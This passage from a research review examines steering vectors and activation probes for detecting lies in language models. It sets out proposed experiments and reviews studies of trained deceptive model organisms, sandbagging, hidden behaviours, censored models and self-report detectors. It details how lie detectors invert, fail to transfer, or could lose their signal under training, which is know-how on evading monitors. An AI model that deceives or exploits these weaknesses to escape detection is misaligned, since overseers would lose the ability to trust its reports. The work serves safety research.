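One remedy is to choose examples in which the correlated feature is as common among the honest answers as among the dishonest ones. Suppose honest and dishonest examples differ by 3 units in honesty and 4 in agreement. If the honest example is more agreeable in every pair, the vector is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. If it is more agreeable in three quarters of the pairs and less agreeable in the rest, the agreement component shrinks to 4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 2, and the scaled vector is about (0.83, 0.55). At strength 2, the worst case in the earlier table changes from −0.4 to about +0.55, so even imperfect balance can eliminate reversals.

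Balancing works only for correlated features the experimenter has thought of, and it requires examples that separate those features from honesty. Expectation-inverted lies separate honesty from the answer that the context calls for. Jayabahu's mixed fitting needs labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. Balancing the vector also doesn't make the model respond to it evenly. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters in their training data and still found some letters easier to steer towards.

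The other remedy is to estimate the companion's direction u and subtract the vector's component along it:

v′ = v − (v·u)u

In the earlier example, this leaves 0.6d, which raises the log-odds by 1.2 on every input at strength 2. Jang and colleagues did something similar with several directions. They recorded activations for the same question under different reply instructions, found the few directions along which these activations differed most consistently, and removed them from the probe. This didn't require labels showing which answers were correct. On the question "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the probe's AUROC rose from 0.650 to 0.802, almost equal to the 0.805 of a probe fitted to that question. They tested this correction only on probes, so it is unknown whether the corrected direction would steer more evenly.

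Projection fails if the experimenter removes the wrong feature. Jayabahu removed the direction that distinguishes the two answer tokens in a simpler version of the game and refitted the probe, but the inverted score stayed at 0.000. Standard statistical corrections can also miss the correlated feature. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* explains that the Fisher discriminant adjusts for variation within each class. A feature that always accompanies honesty does not vary within a class, so this adjustment does not remove it.

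If honesty and its companion are entangled, projecting out the companion also removes some of the honesty. Suppose their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the model's answer responds only to movement along the honesty direction. Projecting the companion out of a perfect honesty vector then reduces the vector's effect by 25%. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, the reduction is 81%.

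## Observations that would tell the explanations apart

All four explanations predict uneven steering, and so does a single, perfectly estimated honesty direction whose gain varies between inputs. Their predictions for other experiments differ:

| Experiment | Poor estimate | Separate directions | Curved, or spread over layers | Interference | One direction, varying gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
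| Use more and broader data | Steering evens out | Each context's own vector still works best | Little change | Evens out only if the data break the correlation | No change |
| Compare contexts' vectors, corrected for noise | Cosine near 1, unless narrow data tilt the vectors | Cosine well below 1 | Depends on where the contexts lie | Depends on whether contexts share the companion | Cosine near 1 |
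| Steer each context with every vector | Some vectors work better everywhere | Vectors work only in their own context | Weak even in the vector's own context | Effects change sign | Some contexts respond more to every vector |
| Ablate the shared direction | Honesty largely survives everywhere | Some contexts keep honesty | Honesty largely survives | The companion's behaviour changes too | Every context loses honesty |
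| Vary the strength | Same curve everywhere, stretched | Flat outside the vector's own context | Reverses as the push grows, or flat at one layer | Opposite slopes from the start | Same maximum at different strengths |
| Let the vector depend on position | No advantage | None once each context has its own vector | Clear advantage if curved | None once the companion is gone | Only the strength needs to vary |
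| Steer at many layers | No special advantage | No special advantage | Clear advantage if spread over layers | No special advantage | No special advantage |
| Project out measured companions | Little change | Little change | Little change | Reversals disappear | Little change |
| Swap the honesty component between matched runs | Weak | Works within a context, not across | Much weaker than swapping everything | Works without reversals if the component is clean | Works, by different amounts |

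These are tendencies, and each experiment can mislead.

### Better estimates

No experiment has yet compared vectors built from one dataset, several datasets and dozens of datasets on the same new inputs. The vectors should have the same length, so that differences in the size of the intervention don't affect the results. If poor estimation causes the unevenness, reversals should become rarer as the number of datasets grows.

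Detection studies often omit the test that would distinguish the explanations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested a deception probe on three new kinds of example. The probe's AUROCs were 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Probes trained on each target scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the activations did contain the information. But each new probe could have learned a different direction, so the result is as compatible with separate directions as with poor estimation of a single one. If one probe trained on all three targets did equally well, poor estimation would be the better explanation.

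The new inputs should also come from different datasets. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* computed and tested its truthfulness directions only on TruthfulQA, and acknowledges that a direction that seems better might just fit that dataset better.

### Correcting a cosine for noise

Suppose that the honesty vectors from two contexts, A and B, have a cosine of 0.4. Part of the shortfall from 1 may be noise, and the size of that part can be estimated. The experimenter splits A's examples into halves, computes a vector from each half, and takes the cosine between the two. This is A's split-half reliability, r_A. Then

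true cosine ≈ observed cosine / √(r_A × r_B)

If both reliabilities are 0.5, a measured cosine of 0.4 corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The division corrects for random errors, which leave the dot product of the two vectors unchanged on average but make each vector longer, and so lower the cosine.

The correction assumes that the errors in one vector are unrelated to the errors in the other and to the true directions. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a similar correction from these assumptions. The reliabilities must also be for vectors computed from as many examples as the vectors being compared. The answer of 0.8 is therefore right only if the observed 0.4 is also a cosine between half-sample vectors. If the 0.4 comes from the full samples, each reliability first needs the Spearman–Brown adjustment,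 2r/(1 + r), which *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) applies to brain recordings. The adjustment raises each reliability from 0.5 to 0.67 and lowers the estimated true cosine to 0.6. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) omits the adjustment and so describes its corrected correlations as a diagnostic, not a calibrated estimate.

Low reliability also magnifies measurement errors. At reliabilities of 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the observed cosine becomes an error of 0.2 in the corrected one. If the measured reliabilities had been 0.35 by chance, the formula would have given a corrected cosine of 1.14, which is impossible. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* treats an effect with a reliability below 0.3 as unresolvable, so a small correlation involving such an effect is not evidence that two things are unrelated.

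Shared irrelevant features can make vectors look more similar than they are. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found that, in a speech model, about a third of the apparent similarity between the directions for two emotions came from using the same speakers for both. For honesty, the equivalent precaution is to use different topics and prompt templates in each context.

Biases specific to one context lower the cosine instead, and the correction cannot remove them because both halves of that context's data share them. If each context adds an unrelated bias of length 2 to an honesty direction of length 1, the cosine is 1/5 = 0.2 even when both reliabilities are perfect. A low corrected cosine therefore rules out noise as the explanation, but not narrow data or interference.

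The cosine between two directions also depends on which dimensions are included. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. The direction for these errors had a cosine of only 0.44 with the equivalent direction for science and mathematics questions. Within the three dimensions along which the medical activations varied most, the cosine was 0.87, and within ten it was 0.97. The ten-dimensional figure is more convincing because the cosine between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.32 in ten dimensions, compared with 0.58 in three. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* addressed the same problem by weighting its cosines by covariance.

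### Steering every context with every vector

A matrix of steering effects compares what vectors do instead of where they point. If there is one honesty direction and little interference, the vector from context i changes the log-odds in context j by about

E(i→j) ≈ α × cᵢ × γⱼ

where cᵢ is how much of the vector lies along the honesty direction and γⱼ is the average gain in context j. The table gives invented effects for two contexts:

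| Cause of the unevenness | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's vector is a poor estimate | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B has a low gain | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Separate directions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If there is one direction, the product of the two own-context effects (A→A and B→B) equals the product of the two cross-context effects (A→B and B→A), whereas if there are separate directions, the own-context product is larger. This comparison requires testing both A's and B's vectors.

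Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, built such a matrix for Llama-3.1-70B. In one context, the prompt told the model to deceive. In the other, it only gave the model an incentive to. Luikham computed a vector from each and used both to push the model towards deception. A second model rated the replies from 0 to 100:

| Type of deception and prompt | No steering | Vector from instructed deception | Vector from spontaneous deception |
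|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, incentive only | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Fabrication, told to be honest | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Omission, incentive only | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Omission, told to be honest | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

For fabrication, the instructed vector was stronger in both contexts, which would happen if the spontaneous vector were a poor estimate. It plausibly was, since the model seldom fabricated spontaneously and there were few examples to compute the vector from. For omission, both vectors worked in both contexts. Neither result looks like the effect of two separate directions, although fabrication may have a context-specific part, since its own-context product is about 3,100 and its cross-context product about 1,800. This comparison is rough because it uses ratings out of 100 rather than log-odds.

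The matrix also needs random vectors as a control. In incentive-only scenarios where the model had fabricated, steering away from deception with the instructed vector made 97% of replies honest, and the spontaneous vector made 86% honest. Random vectors made 35% honest on average, so a good part of the apparent correction does not depend on an honesty direction. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 29 scenarios.

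Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found the pattern that varying gain predicts. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and steered them to mention the cue in their written reasoning. This tests disclosure, which is related to honesty but doesn't involve comparing an answer with a belief. When a vector from one dataset was used on another, its effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with its effect on its original dataset. For transfer between types of cue, the corresponding correlations were 0.87 and 0.11.

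The high correlations are partly artificial, because both effects were measured on the same test questions and against the same unsteered answers. When the researchers measured the two effects on different halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.75 and 0.41. After correction for noise, both were consistent with 1, though the estimate for cues was very imprecise. Each vector also had its own layer, and the effects were changes in percentages, which depend on the starting rate. The averages also hide reversals. When the cue was the professor's opinion and the questions were graduate-level science, steering the largest model raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 6 points, because 22% began to mention it and 16% stopped.

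### Removing the shared direction

If all contexts depend on one shared direction, ablating it should weaken the link between the model's beliefs and its statements in every context. The link should weaken little in any context that has its own direction.

An ablation test needs separate examples for fitting the direction and for measuring the effect of removing it. When Liu removed three error directions from the activations, a probe's accuracy at telling three kinds of error apart fell from 51.4% to 25.8%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. When the directions were fitted on one half of the data and tested on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, so the original drop came from overfitting rather than from removing directions the probe needed to tell the errors apart.

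Probe results can also differ from the model's behaviour. In another of Liu's tests, erasing the error information from the activations lowered the model's accuracy on the medical questions by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures raised it by an average of 0.3 points. A test of honesty should therefore measure both a new probe's accuracy and the model's answers, and compare each with the results of random erasures.

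To avoid pushing every answer the same way, an experiment can set the component to its average over equal numbers of honest and dishonest runs instead of deleting it. A null result would still be weak evidence, because another copy of the information may survive, as in Jayabahu's ablation.

### Dose-response curves

Testing a single steering strength cannot show why two contexts differ. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) used refusal vectors, not honesty vectors, to steer models in ordinary chat and as agents with tools. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect on the agent ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 times the effect in chat, depending on the strength. In one Qwen test, it ranged from 10.05 to 0.84 times. In all five tests that Pinto could score, steering looked stronger in the agent than in chat at some strengths and weaker at others.

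The full curves were more informative. Their maximum effects were almost identical in the two settings, but the steering strength needed for half the effect rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent for Llama and fell from 33.0 to 20.6 for Qwen. A change in gain would produce such a shift, but so would a different starting point. Suppose the log-odds are b + γα, where b is the starting point, γ is the gain and α is the steering strength. The probability then reaches 50% at α = −b/γ, which is 4 when b = −4 and γ = 1. Either halving γ or lowering b to −8 doubles this to 8. The slope of the log-odds against α distinguishes the two explanations, because only a change in gain alters it.

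Incoherent text can produce a false shift. In one OLMo model, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and collapsed to about zero at 43. The fitted curve placed the halfway point at 37, which suggested that the agent needed much stronger steering than the chat model. But the agent's measured responses had passed the halfway mark at a lower strength than the chat model's. Pinto discarded this case and requires at least five strengths that cover a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the halfway point.

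The scoring rule matters for the same reason. *Rift* (2026) first counted a steered answer as a lie if it no longer contained the correct word, and by that rule steering appeared to turn all eight honest answers into lies. The steered answers were incoherent, such as "Harmony" instead of "Mercury". Steering the other way restored the truth in none of eight cases, although the direction separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93.

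### Changing the vector by position or layer

To test for curvature, an experimenter can compare a fixed vector with two alternatives: the same vector at a strength chosen for each input, and a vector whose direction depends on the activation's position. If steering is uneven because the gain varies, adjusting the strength should be enough to correct it, but if the surface is curved, the direction must change too.

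A flexible method can do better for other reasons. It might use the activation's position to identify the context and then apply that context's vector, which would be evidence for separate directions. A fair comparison therefore uses new inputs from a single context. The method must also not be given the answer. For example, Zou and colleagues computed their input-specific vectors by running each input under an honest prompt, so the vectors may have contained the honest answer.

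A test across layers should compare steering with one vector repeated at many layers, with a separate vector for each layer, and with a single-layer push as large as the multi-layer pushes combined. The result would suggest that the honesty direction changes between layers only if the separate vectors worked best. The single layer also needs to be well chosen. Billa found that a logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

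Steering at more layers doesn't always help. Liu tried 29 steering set-ups, some of them at several layers, on 1,273 medical questions, and none corrected the errors. The same code did steer refusals, so a programming mistake is unlikely to explain the failure.

### Removing companions and swapping components

If interference causes reversals, projecting out the companion should eliminate them, while projecting out an unrelated feature with the same cosine to the vector should not. The experimenter should also check that steering no longer changes the companion's own behaviour, such as how often the model agrees or says "yes". If it still does, the projection has failed and the result is not evidence for or against interference. When the companion's direction is unknown, the experimenter can still test for interference by checking whether honesty reverses on the inputs where steering changes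 agreement most.

A swap avoids the problem of choosing a strength. The experimenter runs the same question twice, once in a setting where the model is honest and once where it lies, then copies only the honesty component from one run to the other:

h_lie → h_lie + ((h_honest − h_lie)·d)d

where d is the honesty direction, scaled to length 1. Replacing the whole activation at the same place gives a ceiling. If the full replacement makes the answer honest but the component does not, the information lies elsewhere in the activation, or the estimate of d is poor. The two runs must match in every other way, including the answer letters, or the full replacement will copy those as well.

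An optimiser that searches for the direction with the largest swap effect may find one that merely controls the answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) is about how the objective used to learn a subspace can inflate the subspace's apparent effect in this way. A difference of means avoids this problem because it does not depend on the result of the swap.

Natural differences may also be too small to produce a visible effect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* changed only the component along one direction and compared this with changing a random direction. The two groups of questions differed along the tested direction by only about half a standard deviation. With 80 questions, the paper treats accuracy changes below about ten percentage points as unresolved.

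### Four kinds of steering failure

Billa sorted failures instead of testing one explanation at a time. For prompts on which steering did not produce the target word, he measured five properties, including the activation's projection onto the steering vector and its sensitivity to small random pushes. An automatic clustering method then divided the failures into four types:

| Type | Share of failures | What distinguishes it |
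|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation has a negative projection onto the steering vector |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | All measurements match successful prompts, and the right word ranks second to fifth |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | Small random pushes have large effects |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Low sensitivity and a low projection |

The types only partly correspond to the explanations. Saturation or a slightly weak push would produce a near miss, and low engagement resembles low gain. Billa attributes the wrong-direction failures to the model not knowing the answer, but a direction that does not fit those prompts could produce the same negative projection. The clusters were also only moderately distinct, and the method divides the data into groups even when the properties vary smoothly.

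None of this concerned honesty. The prompts asked for single words, such as the next day of the week, and the shares come from just three kinds of task. The sensitivity measurement would still be useful in a test of honesty, because an input's response to an honesty vector is weaker evidence about honesty if the input also responds strongly to random pushes.

### One direction, a subspace, a cone or uncertainty

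*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tests four hypotheses about deception against one another in Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The deception signal might lie along one direction, in a subspace of several dimensions, or in a cone, or a probe might only detect entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token.

Kumar rejects the single direction because a probe using only the main axis of variation had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five axes scored at least 0.90 in every model. But the main axis can be a poor choice of direction, and a linear classifier defines a single direction even when it combines five axes. Kumar's ordinary probes were linear classifiers, and they scored at least 0.998 on the main dataset.

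Transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence. Probes did much worse on kinds they had not been trained on, even when moved to the layer that suited the new kind. Different kinds of deception may have separate directions, or the training data may have been too narrow. Another of Kumar's experiments shows how much narrow data can matter. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on neutral prose had an average AUROC of 0.485 across eight styles, such as pirate speech and sarcasm. After training on four of the styles, it scored 0.983 on the other four. A single direction could therefore work for all the styles, and the original probe was a poor estimate of it.

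The results clearly rule out entropy as one possible companion. Probe scores had a correlation of at most 0.454 with entropy, and removing the part of the scores that entropy predicted lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. The abstract includes no conclusion about the cone.

The main dataset tests instructions to deceive more than lying. Between 29% and 41% of its "deceptive" answers may not have been lies, because the model sometimes answered correctly despite an instruction to lie. A probe that ranks almost all of these answers with the lies must be detecting the instruction, or the model's response to it. A second dataset, drawn from MASK, compares the model's answers with its beliefs, so it comes closer to measuring honesty. All these experiments read activations without steering the model.

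### A decisive experiment

None of these studies combines the tests on honesty, but one experiment could. It would use at least two families of models and four contexts: stating a known fact under pressure to lie, responding to a user's wrong sum, reporting a mistake made as an agent, and telling an ally or a rival a secret that the model has to infer. The experimenter would first ask neutral questions repeatedly to establish what the model believes, and discard items with inconsistent answers. Within each context, the honest answer would be "yes" as often as "no", agreement as often as disagreement, and what the prompt calls for half the time.

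Each context would need about 1,000 pairs of honest and dishonest examples, split into halves with different topics and templates. If the noise were as large as in the earlier example with 4,000 dimensions, the vectors computed from the two halves would have a cosine similarity of about 0.93. A separate set of inputs would determine the layer and the range of steering strengths.

The experiment would measure the effects on another 400 inputs per context, with the unsteered model lying on half of them. If 30% reversed, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. If two vectors were tested on the same inputs and 20% of the inputs reversed under only one of them, the experiment could detect a difference of about six points in the share of reversals. With 80 inputs, the difference would have to be about 14 points. Testing each input in eight wordings and answer formats would help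 distinguish real reversals from noise.

The controls would be 20 random vectors with the same side effect on neutral text, both signs of every vector, and a refusal vector known to work. The main outcome would be the change in log-odds, with free-text answers as a check. These results would count against each explanation:

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Poor estimate | Reversals stay as common with a reliable vector from broad, balanced data |
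| Separate directions | Vectors work as well in other contexts as in their own, and what remains of them after removing the shared direction has no effect |
| Curved, or spread over layers | Within each context, a fixed vector at one layer works as evenly as the more flexible methods |
| Interference | Reversals stay as common after removing the companions, and changes in the companions' behaviour do not predict them |
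| One direction, varying gain | The ranking of contexts by responsiveness changes from one vector to another |

Some explanations would still be impossible to tell apart. Many narrow contexts, each with its own direction, look like one curved surface, and four contexts are too few to distinguish the two. An unmeasured feature that accompanies honesty, and whose effect varies between inputs, can produce the same matrix as an honesty direction whose gain varies, because the experiment observes only their combined effect. If some feature accompanies honesty in every example anyone can construct, no dataset will show whether the vector contains honesty, that feature or both.

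## What each explanation means for safety arguments based on lie detection

A developer who suspects that a model has hidden goals can ask it, but a model with hidden goals may lie. A detector that reads the model's activations would help if it worked on such lies. Nobody can check this directly, because researchers lack confirmed examples of a highly capable model lying strategically to protect its goals. The case for trusting a detector therefore starts from lies that researchers can produce:

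1. The detector catches the lies in its tests.
2. Lies outside the tests use the same internal signal.
3. The detector reads that signal, and not something else that accompanies the tested lies.
4. Therefore the detector will catch lies outside the tests.

The conclusion also requires the signal to keep its sign and to stay strong enough to cross the detector's threshold.

### Which premise each explanation weakens

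Uneven steering does not appear in this argument, but its possible causes affect the premises differently:

| Cause of uneven steering | Premise it weakens | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly estimated direction | The detector reads the signal | Fit the probe to more kinds of lie |
| Separate directions | Untested lies use the same signal | Fit a probe for each context and claim nothing about other contexts |
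| Curved, or spread over layers | The detector reads the signal | Read several directions or layers, or use a nonlinear classifier |
| Interference | The detector reads the signal | Test on lies without the correlated feature and honest answers with it |
| One direction, varying gain | None | None needed |

A probe's direction splits up in the same way as a steering vector. If d is the direction of the shared signal and the probe uses w = cd + r, its score is

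w·h = c(d·h) + r·h

Suppose that lying raises the first term by 1, and that a correlated feature, such as disagreeing with the user, raises the second term by 2. If every lie in the tests has this feature and no honest answer does, lies score 3 points higher than honest answers, and the probe looks excellent however many such tests are run. In a context where only the honest answers have the feature, lies score 1 point lower, so the probe rates honest answers as more deceptive than lies, even though lying still raises the first term by 1.

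Separate directions weaken the safety argument more, because improving the probe for one context does not help in another. A developer can fit a probe to every known kind of lie, but the argument is meant to cover unknown kinds too. The argument could still succeed if the model also has a general direction that marks every lie, even if that direction has little influence on what the model says. Smith and colleagues argue that no detector can be expected to generalise unless lying involves some consistent internal mechanism. They regard whether one exists as an empirical question, and by default they expect simple kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms.

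If the model's representation of honesty is curved or spread over layers, every lie may carry a signal that a single projection at one layer partly misses. More flexible detectors might find that signal, but they can also more easily fit accidental features of the training examples. Varying gain doesn't harm lie detection, because a probe reads the activation before later layers respond to it.

### Steering and detection can come apart

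A direction can detect lies well but steer badly, like the general truth directions described earlier. A developer therefore should not discard a detector just because its direction steers unevenly.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two Qwen models whose training makes them give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. They used the same 306 pairs of prompts to compute a logistic regression probe and a difference-of-means steering vector. The probe detected false answers on the censored subjects, but steering was less effective at making the models truthful than giving them examples of truthful answers or fine-tuning them on general honesty data. The two directions came from different estimators, so the comparison does not show that the same vector would succeed at detection and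 fail at steering.

Successful steering does not validate a detector either. Suppose honest answers and lies are distributed identically along some direction, but a large shift along it causes later layers to produce a confession. Steering would then work on every input, while the direction's AUROC would be 0.5. The truthfulness vector in Gemma came close to this case, since it steered well with an AUROC of only 0.596.

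Causal experiments can help predict how long a detector is likely to keep working. Smith and colleagues distinguish a deception feature that helps cause lying from one that is only a side product. If the signal is a side product, training that penalises detected lies could remove it and leave the lying intact. That would not be easy if the model cannot lie without moving along the direction the detector measures. Ablation is a more direct test than steering of whether the model needs that direction to lie.

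### How activation probes transfer

One prominent result for probes was weaker when other researchers replicated it. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on matched honest and deceptive prompts and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the alarm threshold from individual token scores, but the paper describes averaging the scores within each reply first. When the replicators set the threshold as described, detection on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. This weakens the argument's opening premise, even before considering transfer.

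Cooney and colleagues then tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies also work on trained ones. For the prompted lies, they gave models trivia questions with one of 64 system prompts that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For the trained lies, they built 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. One kind translates into French on the assumption that the user is a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English.

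They compared two activation probes and a third detector that uses only the model's outputs:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier using yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

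Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies correctly identified, so guessing gives 0.5. The "Did you lie?" probe reads the activation as the model answers that question. In its training data, some models confess after lying and others deny it, so the probe cannot succeed merely by reading the answer.

Part of the failure comes from the threshold. The probes' rankings were still informative, but a balanced accuracy of 0.52 is nearly useless. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would raise an alarm. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 1% on the trained models, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean the probe caught only about 5% of the lies, and 0.65 would mean about 31%. A safety argument therefore needs both the ranking and the threshold to transfer.

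To separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the kind of lie, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to behave like the gender model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe failed on this version too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so the kind of lie was probably the problem, not fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later decline. The researchers fitted new probes to each fine-tuned model, so outdated probes don't explain the decline.

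These results fit both poor estimation and separate directions. The obvious fixes have had limited success. More varied training data lowered the median balanced accuracy of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on prompted lies from 0.84 to 0.81, helping on some models and hurting on others. The researchers also searched over layers and considered small neural networks as well as linear classifiers, but they chose among these options using prompted lies. They suggest combining several layers and training on many different model organisms.

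Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. This is somewhat encouraging, because if the signal becomes clearer as models improve, detectors for future models might be easier to build. But the trend comes only from prompted lies, on which the detectors already worked fairly well.

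EleutherAI, a research group, reported more severe failures in a 2026 retrospective on a lie-detection competition. It tested five fixed linear probes on many datasets covering factual lies, secret-keeping, deliberate underperformance, concealment by agents and other behaviour. Each probe did very well on some datasets and inverted on at least one. EleutherAI concludes that the probes find genuine signals of lying in particular settings, but that the role of those signals changes between settings.

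An inverted probe still contains information, and a developer who knew where it inverts could flip its sign there. But a developer cannot use a probe whose sign is unknown to support an argument about unknown lies. Inversion does not prove that lies lack a shared signal, because it can also happen when training labels for truth coincide with labels for something else, as in the secret-bit game. EleutherAI's probes were mostly trained on the competition's development data, which consisted largely of short false statements about facts. Its own entry used a linear probe only when the conversation involved tools and another detector had found no factual claims to check.

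The censored models provide the best example of successful transfer. Casademunt and colleagues fitted their probe to pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but one came after an instruction to give accurate information and the other after an instruction to give false information. The probe was never fitted to political subjects, yet on the smaller model it detected false answers about them nearly as well as asking the model to assess its own answers. On the larger model it did somewhat worse. The researchers chose the layer and the wording of the instructions partly by testing on answers to ten censored questions, so the transfer was not entirely blind.

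The lies in this test differ from those told by the model organisms, which may explain the different results. A false account of the Tiananmen protests is a false statement about the world, so a truth direction might detect it. A model that denies knowing the user's gender makes a false statement about itself, which a probe for factual truth may not cover. Casademunt and colleagues also labelled answers by their factual accuracy, so a probe could do well by detecting falsehood without detecting dishonesty. The test is still valuable because no experimenter trained these models to deceive, and a signal from simple instructions transferred to their lies.

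### Asking the model is a different method

Self-report detectors use a model's answers to questions about whether it lied. They do not need a direction in activation space, but they work only if the model can identify its lies and reports them accurately. A failure of self-report is therefore weak evidence about directions.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to train this ability. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, including factual lies, sycophancy, deliberate underperformance and misleading explanations of the model's own reasoning. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on half the types of lie to answer questions such as "Did you lie?" AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking an unmodified model. Neither longer training nor combining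 more datasets closed the gap.

The detectors transferred best between lies that looked alike. Training on cases where a model denied being able to work with text pictures helped detect cases where it played chess badly on purpose, since both involve claims of inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Separate directions would produce a similar pattern, but so could fine-tuning that taught the models to recognise each setting's wording.

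Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, examples in the prompt marked the right option with a star. The model then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the star. If information about the star's influence doesn't reach the part of the computation that produces the justification, training the model to answer "Did you lie?" cannot supply it. They did not test this mechanism, and they limit their negative result to fine-tuning on model outputs. Methods that read activations might do better, though they have their own problems with generalisation.

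Simple questions can detect lies surprisingly well in stronger models. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 in Hopkins and colleagues' tests. Models generally did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves, perhaps because a direct question encourages them to stay in character. Casademunt and colleagues similarly found that a censored model judged its own answer almost as well as an uncensored model did when they presented the answer as another model's. When they asked the smaller model directly about its last reply, it confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

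False confessions can be a serious problem even in ordinary models. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have, and it confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

A judge that reads only the conversation may also succeed without learning anything about the suspect's beliefs. EleutherAI demonstrated this with 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 always gave the same reply, that it did not know the answer. For half of the questions, separate tests showed that it did know. Three judge models distinguished the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to estimate how hard each question was. When the denials were about the suspect model itself and had no outside factual answer, the judges did no better than chance. Claims about hidden goals are also of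 this kind, so good results on trivia are little evidence that a judge can detect lies about them.

A judge that read the model's written reasoning did best at detecting Cooney and colleagues' trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This method is neither an activation probe nor self-report in the sense above. The judge had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

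### Whether the labelled lies are lies

All these scores depend on labels. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They give three reasons why existing examples may not qualify.

Some deception is a reflex, as when a stick insect misleads predators without planning to. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be doing nothing more sophisticated. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, acts on a view of what the opponent will believe. To show that a model is more like the player, researchers would have to change what it believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

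Other examples may be fiction. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who must reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and racing pulse, as in a short story. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. After MASK prompts, by contrast, a request to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The claim to be Qwen may therefore have been sincere, even though it contradicts Gemini's answers elsewhere.

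A detector that catches reflexive falsehoods and role-play may miss strategic lies, but one that fails on reflexive falsehoods might still catch strategic lies if only those involve a consistent mechanism. Poor transfer in current tests therefore doesn't prove that a detector would fail on strategic lies, where it matters most, but it leaves the developer without evidence that the detector would succeed.

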